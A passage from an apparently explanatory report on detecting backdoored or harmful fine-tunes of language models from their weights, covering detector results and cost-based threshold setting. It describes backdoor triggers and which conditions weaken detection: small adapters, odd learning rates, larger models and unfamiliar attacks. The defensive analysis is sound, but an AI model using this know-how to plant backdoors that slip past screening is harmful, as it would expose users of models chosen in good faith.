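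However, the separation rose only from 3.28 at 1 per cent contamination to 3.67 at 20 per cent, whereas Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score shifts in proportion to the harmful share. Something other than the harmful content may be raising the score in all the contaminated runs.

The results also depended on the base model. At 5 per cent contamination, the AUROC was at least 0.95 on three of the four architectures but only about 0.82 on SmolLM2-1.7B. Scores for clean prompts varied far more on that model, with a standard deviation of 578 compared with 0.59 on Qwen. On Qwen, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. Parekh treats this as a form of evasion, but many people use small adapters because they take less compute to train.

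Zhong and Raghunathan's method monitors prompts using the main directions of the weight difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the method flags 56 to 100 per cent of prompts that contain a backdoor trigger, with false positives on at most 1 per cent of prompts. These rates are clearly per prompt, so they are useful for monitoring traffic to one deployed model. A screener of uploads can't use them in the alert formula, which requires shares of models.

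A detector's error rate per prompt does not determine its error rate per model. Suppose a screener runs 300 prompts through each clean fine-tune and flags the model if any prompt is flagged. If each prompt independently has a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, 95 per cent of clean fine-tunes will be flagged. If the same number of false positives all came from one peculiar model in every hundred, only 1 per cent would be flagged. A detector that recognises every prompt containing a trigger will still miss a harmful model if none of the 300 prompts contains the trigger.

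### Attacks and adapters outside the training set

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled a much bigger collection, made up of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, and used four fifths for training and one fifth for testing. Their detector is a neural network that takes the raw weight changes as input, more than a billion numbers for each Llama-2-7B adapter. They trained a separate detector for each combination of attack, adapter type and base model, and each had an average accuracy between 98 and 100 per cent.

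Accuracy combines missed backdoors and false alarms, which matter very differently to a screener. The lowest accuracy among the attacks was 98.33 per cent. If half of the test adapters were clean, the false alarm rate could have been anywhere from zero, if every error was a missed backdoor, to 3.3 per cent, if every error was a false alarm. The higher rate would mean about 330 false alarms a month in the worked example.

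Sun and colleagues trained each detector three times. The figures after the ± sign show how much the results varied between those trainings, not how much they would change with other adapters. For a LoRA variant called DoRA, AUROC was 1.000 in all three trainings, but accuracy averaged 98.00 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.65. The detector had scored the backdoored adapters above the clean ones, so the errors came from a threshold in the wrong place.

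All of these detectors had trained on the attack they were tested on. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to test a detector on attacks it had not trained on. Their detector computes 16 statistics for each of the model's attention heads, small units that help relate words to one another, and combines them in a weighted formula. On new adapters of kinds it had trained on, the pooled AUROC was 0.9986.

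Pitzalis and colleagues then tested the detectors on adapters for sorting news articles into topics, with four backdoors triggered by a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style. When trained on one backdoor and tested on another, Z-PEFT had an average AUROC of 0.872. PEFTGuard averaged 0.815, after scoring at least 0.996 on the backdoors it was trained on. When trained on three backdoors and tested on the fourth, Z-PEFT averaged 0.943 and PEFTGuard scored 0.840. That comparison may be somewhat unfair to PEFTGuard, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours.

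The gap was much wider for another set of adapters, in which the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" triggered toxic answers. Z-PEFT separated these from clean adapters perfectly when its training had included the same attack, but its AUROC was only 0.635 when it had not. Z-PEFT also did poorly on an unfamiliar type of adapter. After training on every type except AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the adapter's rank during training, it had an AUROC of 0.263 on AdaLoRA adapters. This is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and means that when a clean adapter was paired with a harmful one, the clean one was rated more suspicious about three quarters of the time.

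Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector that used five statistics instead of twenty. It did no better than chance, but it failed even on the attacks it was trained on, so this result is weak evidence about the full detector. Nobody has yet tested the full detector on unfamiliar attacks.

Z-PEFT's accuracy figures look higher than its AUROCs would suggest, and a screener shouldn't rely on them because the researchers set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in each test. In the worked example, this would be like knowing that exactly ten of the 10,000 fine-tunes are harmful and flagging the ten with the highest scores. The researchers acknowledge this and describe accuracy as a measure of how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones.

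The table gives a rough estimate, based on these AUROCs, of how many of the ten harmful fine-tunes in the worked example a screener would expect to find. The estimate is based on the assumption that the scores of harmful and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width.

| Published result | AUROC | Found with 100 false alarms | Found with 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT, familiar attacks | 0.9986 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
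| Z-PEFT, new attack after training on three | 0.943 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Z-PEFT, new attack after training on one | 0.872 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| CANARY on SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Z-PEFT, unfamiliar "SolidGoldMagikarp" backdoor | 0.635 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The real distributions could give better or worse results than bell curves, so the individual numbers are not very reliable, though the size of the drop is more believable. An AUROC of 0.943 would be respectable in many fields, but here it would mean finding fewer than half of the harmful models while raising 100 false alarms.

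### False alarms from an unusual training recipe

Harmless fine-tunes differ in their training settings as well as their data. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Khilar found that a difference in learning rate alone could produce false alarms.

Khilar measures how strongly a model's weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary, relative to what is normal for clean fine-tunes, and uses the highest value as the model's score. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models held out of the calibration. Every backdoored model in the experiments scored above it. But when Khilar scored six clean models trained with a different recipe, two were also over the threshold. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

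A model that changed less probably looks more suspicious because Khilar subtracts the model diff of a known clean fine-tune from that of the suspect. Fine-tunes of the same base have a lot in common, and the subtraction is meant to remove the common part. If an ordinary fine-tune moves the weights by 4 units in a direction that every fine-tune shares, subtracting one ordinary fine-tune from another leaves about 0. But a fine-tune at a quarter of the learning rate might move them only 1 unit, so the subtraction leaves −3. This remainder looks unusual, although it comes entirely from the clean model used for comparison.

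Rescaling each model diff to the typical size for clean fine-tunes before subtracting fixes this. In the invented case, the 1 becomes a 4 and the remainder disappears. With rescaling, none of Khilar's six clean models triggered an alert, and the screen still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, an earlier paper on detecting backdoors from weights, also found normalisation particularly effective when combined with subtracting a reference model.

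The appearance and disappearance of the two false alarms is good evidence that the learning rate caused them, but very poor evidence of the false alarm rate. By the formula above, zero alarms in six models is compatible with a rate of up to 39 per cent, or about 3,900 false alarms a month. All the models also learned the same artificial task, answering questions about capital cities.

The rank of a LoRA adapter can affect a fixed threshold even more strongly. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoored adapters let an injection through whenever it began with a certain reference to a technical standard. Lelle's diff score, which measures how unevenly the changes are spread over the parts of the model, was higher for every backdoored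 adapter than for any clean adapter of the same rank, at ranks 8, 16 and 32.

But the scores overall differed by rank. The threshold that worked at rank 16 caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all of the clean ones at rank 32. If 5 per cent of the harmless uploads in the worked example had rank 32, a screener who applied the rank-16 threshold to everything would get about 500 false alarms from them alone. This is fairly easy to fix, because each adapter comes with a configuration file that lists its rank, so the screener can use a separate threshold for each rank. The learning rate is harder to correct for, because although a provider knows it, a hub may have no record of it and would have to rely on rescaling.

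### Other base models and larger ones

Changing the base model can make a detector rank adapters less accurately. Lelle's score had an AUROC of 1.000 on 34 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 0.65 on adapters for the 7B version, where no other single statistic of the same type exceeded 0.70. On the 7B adapters, the random seed affected the scores more than the number of backdoored training examples did.

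Khilar cites this result as a sign that detection from weights gets worse with scale. The difference between the two AUROCs is weak evidence for this, because the 7B test included only four clean adapters and 19 backdoored ones. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.93 for the 7B AUROC of 0.65. The backdoors also differed between the two models. Five poisoned examples made the trigger work 58 per cent of the time on the 7B model but had no effect on the 1.5B model. If a larger model needs fewer examples to learn a backdoor, the backdoor may leave a fainter trace in the weights.

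Size can't be the whole explanation. On Llama-3.2-1B, which is smaller than the original Qwen model, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.56. Several other statistics, such as the average size of the changes, separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six adapters, and with several statistics tried, one or more could easily succeed by luck. Lelle concludes that the weight-based score has to be calibrated for each base model, whereas a test that ran the adapters worked on the other models with the same thresholds.

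TrojAI, a long-running US government research programme on detecting backdoors in AI models, had similar findings across a larger body of work. Khilar's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that detection from weights works best when the model is small and there are reference models to compare it with, and that it does much worse on big, complicated models. The programme also covered image classifiers and game-playing systems, so the conclusion isn't specifically about fine-tuned language models.

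The big adapter collection provides contrary evidence. PEFTGuard's accuracy was 99.67 per cent on Llama-2-13B and 100 per cent on the 7B version. Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.998 on the 13B model. In both cases the researchers had trained the detector on labelled adapters for the same model and tested it on familiar attacks. These results show that a detector can work at 13 billion parameters if it has enough examples to learn from, but not that a score developed on a small model will keep working on a large one.

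Scores may transfer so badly partly because the best statistic varies by base model. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried their statistics one at a time, the best was the concentration of the change in its strongest direction for Qwen, a measure of extreme values for Llama, and a measure of how evenly the change is spread for Gemma. Khilar's method worked on three architectures, but its safety margin was smaller on those it wasn't developed on. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2-360M but only 1.3 to 4.5 times on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the threshold was based on a single clean model.

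Customers often fine-tune models far larger than those used to test these detectors. Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, and the largest language model that Sun and colleagues or Pitzalis and colleagues used has 13 billion. Parekh expects CANARY to work at 70 billion and above, but calls testing this the most consequential open problem.

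## Weighing false alarms against missed harmful models

No published detector separates harmful from harmless fine-tunes reliably enough for a screener to ignore either false alarms or missed harmful models. Catching more harmful models means stopping more harmless ones, and where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

### What each error costs and who pays

A false alarm uses the screener's computing time and a reviewer's attention. It also harms the honest developer, whose model arrives late or never, as with the OpenAI customer whose data-analysis fine-tune failed the safety tests. The developer's training fee may be wasted too. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 for each fine-tune they made through OpenAI's service. A blocked developer may also take later work elsewhere.

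A missed model can do harm until someone discovers it, and sometimes afterwards. Most of this harm falls on outsiders, such as the users of a backdoored assistant or the victims of someone who got instructions from a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. A screener that considers only its own losses, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, will therefore let too many harmful models through.

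The harm a missed model can do also depends on whether the screener can withdraw it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, explains that the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But a provider still has to notice the problem. OpenAI keeps existing fine-tunes available until it retires their base model, and it will retire the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in January 2027, so an unnoticed harmful fine-tune of that model could run for up to 21 months.

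Suppose, as an invented example, that a harmful fine-tune does $1,000 of harm a day and takes 100 days to discover. If a provider hosts the model and withdraws it then, the miss has cost $100,000. If the model is on a hub, the hub can delete the page, but people who already have the file may keep using it. If they do half as much harm a day for two more years, the total is $465,000. Most hub uploads get very few downloads, though, so many misses there would cost far less.

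### The cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a particular fine-tune is harmful, given its diff score. Write C_FA for the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless fine-tune and C_miss for the cost of releasing a harmful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Then

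expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_FA

expected cost of releasing = p × C_miss.

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The worked example assumes, for illustration, that a wrongful block costs $500 (the $120 fee plus reviewer time, delay and the chance of losing the customer) and a miss costs $100,000. The screener should then block any fine-tune whose probability of being harmful is above 500 / 100,500, or about 0.5 per cent. That includes a model that is 99 per cent likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

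A diff score is not a probability, so the screener has to convert it. The likelihood ratio of a score is how common that score is among harmful fine-tunes divided by how common it is among harmless ones. It multiplies the odds before screening, π / (1 − π), just as an alert does. The screener should therefore block when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − π) / π] × (C_FA / C_miss).

With a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, this is 999 × 0.005, or about 5.

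An average alert in the worked example has a likelihood ratio of 90, but the rule applies to fine-tunes right at the threshold, where the evidence for an alert is weakest. Suppose that lowering the threshold slightly would raise recall from 90 to 95 per cent and the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent. Each month, the screener would catch an extra half a harmful fine-tune on average, saving $50,000, and wrongly block another 100 harmless ones, costing about $50,000. The likelihood ratio of these extra alerts is the gain in recall divided by the rise in the false alarm rate, 5 / 1, which is the break-even value. If lowering the threshold again added only two points of recall for another point of false alarms, it would save $20,000 a month but cost $50,000.

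Elkan warns that people often measure the gains and losses in such a calculation from different baselines. A screener might record a $100,000 saving for each backdoored model it blocks and a $100,000 loss for each one it misses. That counts the same harm twice and halves the blocking threshold to 0.25 per cent.

### When the cost of a miss is a guess

The $500 is a fairly ordinary business estimate, but nobody knows the cost of a miss to within a factor of ten. The table shows the effect of varying that cost across a 100-fold range. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the scores of harmless and harmful models follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 90 per cent recall at a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

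| Cost of a miss | Block above this probability | Likelihood ratio needed | Harmless fine-tunes blocked a month | Harmful fine-tunes missed a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4.8% | 50 | 19 | 2.4 |
| $100,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 122 | 0.9 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 534 | 0.2 |

The number of honest developers blocked each month rises from 19 to 534, so the uncertainty matters a great deal. In the bottom row, where a miss costs $1,000,000, the expected harm from an average fine-tune is $1,000 before any screening, twice the cost of wrongly blocking it. Without diff scores, the screener would therefore do best to release nothing.

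The screener should set the threshold using the average cost of a miss, not the middle row of the table, because expected cost depends on that average, and large values dominate it. If the three values in the table are equally likely, the average is $370,000, and the screener should block above 0.14 per cent rather than the middle row's 0.5 per cent.

Uncertainty about prevalence affects blocking decisions in the same way as uncertainty about the harm of a miss. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that doubling the prior probability of the rare class has the same effect as doubling the penalty for missing it. A screener that assumes one covertly malicious fine-tune in 10,000 when the true number is ten will block as though each miss were a tenth as harmful as it is.

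### Why a test justifies a lower threshold than a block

So far, every alert has led to a block, which is the most drastic response, but a screener can also order a further test. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out the equivalent choice for doctors, who can leave a patient alone, order a diagnostic test or treat straight away. They derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the higher one, and otherwise orders the test and acts on the result.

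Suppose that a behavioural test costs $100, recognises 90 per cent of harmful fine-tunes and wrongly condemns 1 per cent of harmless ones. These figures are illustrative. Testing a fine-tune and blocking it if it fails has an expected cost of

100 + (1 − p) × 0.01 × 500 + p × 0.1 × 100,000,

where the three terms are the test itself, wrongful blocks and remaining misses. This is less than the cost of releasing the fine-tune untested when p is above about 0.12 per cent, and less than the cost of blocking it untested when p is below about 3.8 per cent. The screener should therefore start testing at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, whereas a block needed 5. A weaker test is useful over a narrower range. If it recognised only half of the harmful models, testing would be the best choice only between 0.21 and 0.78 per cent.

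In the worked example, the average flagged model has an 8.3 per cent chance of being harmful, so at these costs the screener should block it without testing it. That would mean blocking about 11 harmless fine-tunes for every harmful one, which many people would consider unfair to the developers. If they are right, $500 is too low a cost to assign to a wrongful block. At $5,000, the upper threshold rises to 32 per cent, and the screener should test the average flagged model first.

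Some tests are cheap enough to justify a very low threshold. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent cost about $1 per fine-tune when it could only read the training data and question the two models. With those tools, it detected 20.3 per cent of the attacks at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The setup that detected 56.2 per cent used more tools and cost more. Under the illustrative costs above, the $1 audit is the best choice when the probability of harm is between about 0.03 and 0.6 per cent. Above that range, blocking without an audit is cheaper. The prevalence in the worked example, 0.1 per cent, is within the range, so a provider with no diff scores could justify auditing every fine-tune. The provider would then have to decide whether a diff screen before the audit was still worth its cost.

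The calculation treats the test as pass or fail, but an auditing agent returns a risk score from 0 to 10. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that treating a graded test as pass or fail leads doctors to test too little, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A screener could also vary the cut-off, for example by failing a fine-tune with a very suspicious diff score at an audit score of 6 but requiring a 9 for one that barely triggered an alert. Varying the cut-off makes the audit useful over a wider range of prior probabilities.

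### Weakened refusals and covert backdoors

Assigning the same loss to every missed harmful model is a simplification. Elkan notes that losses can differ from case to case, as when the loss from a fraudulent card payment equals the size of the payment. If a fine-tuned model could cause several kinds of harm, the expected loss from releasing it is the sum of each kind's probability times the loss it would cause.

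Egler and colleagues give a mild example of weakened refusals. They fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions. The auditing agent then asked for ways to destroy property, using a simple letter-substitution code. The base model decoded the request and refused, but the fine-tuned model answered with a short list that included arson, graffiti and sabotage. The list would be of little help to anyone.

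Suppose that missing a model with weakened refusals costs $2,000 and missing one with a covert backdoor costs $500,000. A fine-tune has a 10 per cent chance of weakened refusals and a 0.1 per cent chance of a backdoor. The expected harm from releasing it is $200 from weakened refusals plus $500 from a backdoor, compared with about $450 from blocking it. The possible backdoor makes blocking the better choice, even though it is much less likely than weakened refusals. If the screener could rule out a backdoor, it should release the model and perhaps warn the customer.

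For a hub, missing an openly uncensored model may also be less serious than missing other harmful models. Uncensored models can do serious harm, and the two in the Combating Terrorism Center's article, whose refusals had been removed, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of harmful requests. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of such models are already on Hugging Face, so one more gives a would-be attacker little that is new. A missed backdoor, by contrast, harms people who chose the model in good faith and would otherwise have used a safe one. Missing an uncensored model is more serious for a provider of closed models, because a customer who removes the refusals from a model more capable than any open one gains something unavailable elsewhere.

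A screener should also consider severity when judging a detector. Suppose that eight of the ten harmful fine-tunes in the worked example have weakened refusals and two have backdoors, with the costs given above. A detector that finds only the eight with weakened refusals has a recall of 80 per cent but prevents less than 2 per cent of the harm, while one that finds only the two with backdoors has a recall of 20 per cent and prevents 98 per cent of the harm.

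### The objection that some harms have no price

A missed model might contribute to a disaster that kills many people. One objection to the cost rule is that no dollar figure for such a disaster is meaningful, and that any figure large enough to be taken seriously would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The arithmetic partly supports this. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a missed fine-tune leads to a $10 billion disaster adds $1,000,000 to the expected cost of a miss. With the earlier $100,000, this would raise the number of harmless fine-tunes blocked from about 120 a month to more than 500. A one in a million chance adds only $10,000, which hardly matters. Nobody has evidence to distinguish these probabilities, so the threshold would depend on a guess.

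The Combating Terrorism Center's article criticises decisions driven by such guesses. It argues that concern about speculative catastrophes already diverts attention and money from current harms such as fraud and radicalisation. In screening, the equivalent would be reviewers spending all their time on faint signs of a catastrophic backdoor while ordinary malicious models got through. But the article does not dismiss rare disasters, since it also warns that releasing open-weight models could be catastrophically irreversible.

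Choosing a threshold implies a dollar cost for missing a harmful model, even if the screener declines to state one. Under the bell-curve assumption, a fine-tune right at the worked example's threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 6.6. By the cost rule, that threshold is best only if a miss costs about $76,000. Someone who thinks that figure is far too low has a reason to lower the threshold, even if they can't say what the right figure is.

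### Fixing a minimum recall

The main alternative is to set a limit on how many harmful models the screener may miss, then raise as few false alarms as possible within that limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) describes this approach, known as Neyman-Pearson classification. Under mild assumptions, the best rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio (*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, 2025), so only the way of choosing the threshold differs. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, gives two reasons to prefer a fixed limit: the cost approach requires known costs, and it does not guarantee that either error rate stays below a chosen level.

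A threshold that keeps the measured error within a limit can still let the true error exceed it. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and set the threshold on each so that the measured error was no more than 5 per cent. The true error was above 5 per cent for about half of the resulting classifiers. To address this, they hold back some examples of the more important class, here harmful fine-tunes, and choose a threshold with a safety margin. To be 95 per cent confident that recall is at least 95 per cent, the screener needs at least 59 held-out harmful fine-tunes. With exactly 59, the threshold must be low enough to flag them all. The arithmetic is the same as for a test with no false alarms.

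A high minimum recall can be expensive. Under the bell-curve assumption, requiring a recall of 95 per cent in the worked example means about 250 false alarms a month, and requiring 99 per cent means about 1,000. Setting a minimum recall also implicitly sets a cost for each missed harmful model. By the cost rule, that cost is about $280,000 at 95 per cent recall and $3.3 million at 99 per cent.

Limiting missed harmful models causes many more false alarms when harmful and harmless models look alike. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes how, as two possibilities become harder to tell apart, a test that keeps the probability of one error below a small limit α makes the other error with a probability that approaches 1 − α. Z-PEFT, trained on one attack, had an AUROC of 0.872 on new attacks. If the scores of harmful and harmless models each followed a bell curve, catching 95 per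 cent of the harmful ones at that AUROC would mean flagging about half of all harmless fine-tunes, or more than 5,000 a month. Tong and colleagues had a similar difficulty with historical data on state-led mass killings, which began in only 60 of 6,365 cases. To keep false alarms to 40 per cent, they suggested accepting that the classifier might miss up to 20 per cent of the killings.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit both false alarms and misses by leaving uncertain cases undecided and referring them for further assessment. This suits a screener that has a second test. However, the limits cover only the cases that receive a decision, so harmful fine-tunes in the undecided group do not count as misses, and whether they are caught depends on the further assessment.

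The most serious weakness of a minimum recall is that it applies only to attacks like those in the test set. Tong and colleagues assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Rava and Gang's guarantee still holds when prevalence changes, but not when the characteristics of harmful cases change. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in both harmless and harmful cases through transfer learning, which applies data from one setting to a related one. However, the screener cannot tell how closely an unseen attack is related to the known ones.

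Recall varies even among known attacks. Egler and colleagues' agent did worst on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up bad behaviour from number sequences written by a misaligned model. An average recall of 95 per cent could therefore include one method that nearly always evades detection, and attackers who can try several methods will tend to settle on that one. Setting a minimum recall for each known type of attack helps, but it requires 59 independent examples of each. The cost rule also requires knowing how harmful fine-tunes score, because the likelihood ratio can't be calculated without that information.

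A screener can measure the false alarm rate much more easily than the miss rate, because it sees thousands of harmless fine-tunes. It can therefore limit false alarms to the number it can handle and catch as many harmful models as that limit allows, with no guarantee of how many it will miss.

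## Setting the threshold

To limit false alarms to a target such as 1 per cent of harmless models, a screener has to find the diff score that only that share of harmless models would exceed. The screener estimates this threshold by scoring a set of clean fine-tunes. The set should exclude the clean models used to train the detector, because the detector may have learned to give those unusually low scores.

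### Mean plus two standard deviations

Parekh sets the threshold for CANARY at the average clean score plus two standard deviations. In the worked example, this rule gives about 227 false alarms a month if clean scores follow a normal distribution.

A screener can use this rule with only a few dozen clean fine-tunes, but the threshold will be imprecise. For normally distributed scores, its typical error is √(3/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of clean models. With 20 clean models, that is about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, which could mean anywhere from about 80 to 540 false alarms a month.

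The assumption of a normal distribution is a bigger weakness. CANARY's score is a sum of squares, which can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a long upper tail is likely. If clean scores followed an exponential distribution, a common long-tailed distribution whose standard deviation equals its average, the share above the threshold would be e⁻³, or 5 per cent. That would produce about 500 false alarms a month. For a distribution of unknown shape, the best guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which limits the share to at most 20 per cent.

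A stricter threshold increases the relative error from wrongly assuming a normal distribution. If the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean instead of two, a normal distribution puts 0.1 per cent of harmless models above it, or about ten a month. An exponential distribution puts 1.7 per cent above it, or about 167 a month.

CANARY averages its score over 10 to 30 prompts, which should bring the score's distribution closer to normal if the prompts vary independently. Parekh's results suggest that it may still not be close enough. At 1 per cent contamination, the averages of the two score distributions are 3.28 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.99 if both were normal. Parekh measured 1.000, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.997, though small samples could also explain the difference.

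A screener can check the assumption by counting how many held-out clean fine-tunes exceed the threshold. An average well above the median is also a warning sign, because it often means that a few extreme models are inflating the standard deviation. Suppose the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, 19 clean scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a twentieth clean model scores 30. That one model raises the threshold from 12 to about 20, so a harmful model that scores 15 is no longer flagged. Taking logarithms of the scores first makes a distribution with a long upper tail more symmetrical and reduces the effect of extreme values.

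### An upper quantile of clean scores

A screener with more clean fine-tunes can set the threshold without assuming a shape for the distribution of clean scores. For a target false alarm rate α and n clean fine-tunes, it rounds α(n + 1) down to a whole number ℓ and sets the threshold just above the ℓ-th highest clean score. With 1,000 clean fine-tunes and a target of 1 per cent, ℓ is 10, so the screener flags any model that scores above the tenth-highest clean fine-tune.

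The false alarm rate is then 1 per cent on average over many possible sets of clean models, but a screener has only one set, and its highest scores depend partly on chance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, if scores vary continuously, the true false alarm rate varies between sets according to a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. The table gives the resulting 95 per cent ranges for a target of 1 per cent in the worked example.

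| Clean fine-tunes | ℓ | True false alarm rate | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–3.6% | 3–360 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.3–2.2% | 30–220 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.7% | 50–170 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 0.6–1.5% | 60–150 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% | 80–120 |

The typical relative error is about 1/√ℓ, which is about 32 per cent with ten clean scores at the top and 10 per cent with 100. Bates and colleagues point out that a 1 per cent target can produce a true rate above 1.5 per cent even with 1,600 clean examples. Under the formula, the chance of this is about 3 per cent.

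A screener that must not exceed its target false-alarm rate can leave a margin by setting a higher threshold. With a target of 1 per cent and 1,000 clean fine-tunes, a threshold just above the sixth highest score keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below the target for about 93 per cent of possible clean sets. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.6 per cent, but it also lowers recall.

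Khilar sets the threshold at the highest held-out clean score, the case ℓ = 1. With n held-out clean models, this rule's average false alarm rate is 1/(n + 1). For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Khilar had only one such model, so the average is one half, and the true rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The threshold can also only rise as the screener collects more clean models, so recall can only fall, whereas a threshold set at a fixed quantile converges to a stable value.

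Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set their thresholds using both clean and backdoored models. They put the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score. If the two groups had overlapped, they would have chosen the threshold that maximized recall minus the false alarm rate. This fallback rule gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, but in the worked example the first is a tenth of a harmful model and the second is about 100 harmless ones. By the cost rule, the fallback is the best choice only if missing a harmful model costs 999 times as much as blocking a harmless one, or about $500,000 at $500 a block.

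The quantile method assumes that the clean fine-tunes are a fair sample of the harmless models that will arrive. If they came from only four datasets, the ranges in the table are too narrow. A screener can test for this by removing one dataset at a time and seeing how far the threshold moves. It can also check the share of uploads it flags in the first weeks, which should be close to 1 per cent with a 1 per cent target, because almost all uploads are harmless. If the share is 3 per cent, the clean sample is probably unlike the uploads.

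### A fixed number of alerts

A team that can investigate 25 models a week may prefer to flag the 25 highest-scoring uploads each week, whatever their scores. This method needs scores that are comparable between uploads but no clean fine-tunes, and it keeps the workload constant. If the worked example's 10,000 uploads arrive evenly over four weeks, the team handles 100 alerts a month, about as many as with a 1 per cent threshold.

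The results can vary widely from week to week. The ten harmful fine-tunes average 2.5 a week, and if they arrive independently, about one week in 12 has none, so every alert that week is false. If someone uploaded 60 backdoored models in another week, the team would find at most 25, even if those models had the 60 highest scores. A fixed threshold with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate would flag 54 of them, along with about 25 harmless models.

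Harmless models can also crowd harmful ones off the list. If 200 customers train on a new dataset that produces high scores, their models could fill all 25 places. An attacker could do this deliberately by uploading a few dozen odd but harmless fine-tunes alongside a backdoored one.

A weekly list also delays decisions. A hub that publishes uploads immediately would leave a harmful model available for up to a week before ranking it. The hub could instead compare each upload's score with the 25th highest score from the previous week, but then the number of alerts would vary again.

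The team should record the 25th highest score over time. A sudden rise suggests that something is pushing other models off the list. If reviewers keep finding harmful models near the bottom of the list, there are probably more just below it. Clean fine-tunes help estimate how many harmless models to expect on the list. If ten out of 1,000 clean models score above the 25th upload, about 1 per cent of harmless uploads should too. That is 25 out of 2,500, so the whole list could easily be harmless.

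### Limiting the share of false alerts

A screener can use the same comparison to set the threshold, lengthening the list of alerts only while the expected number of false alerts stays below a chosen share of the list. In any one batch, the share of alerts that are false is one minus the precision. The average of this share across batches is called the false discovery rate.

The calculation starts with a conformal p-value for each upload, which measures how unusual its score would be for a harmless model:

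p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 clean fine-tunes score at least as high as an upload, the upload's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A harmless upload has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of a p-value that low. Bates and colleagues treat low scores as suspicious, so their formula uses the opposite inequality.

The screener then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m uploads and a target share q, it has three steps:

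1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Flag the k uploads with the smallest p-values. If no k meets the condition, flag nothing.

The condition works because flagging every upload with a p-value up to t produces at most about mt false alerts. If there are k alerts in total, the false share is at most about mt/k, which the second step keeps at or below q.

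For rare harmful models, the procedure needs a very large clean set. Suppose that the screener in the worked example wants at most 10 per cent of alerts to be false, and that ten uploads score above every clean fine-tune. Each of the ten has the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). The screener can flag them if

1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.1 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.0001,

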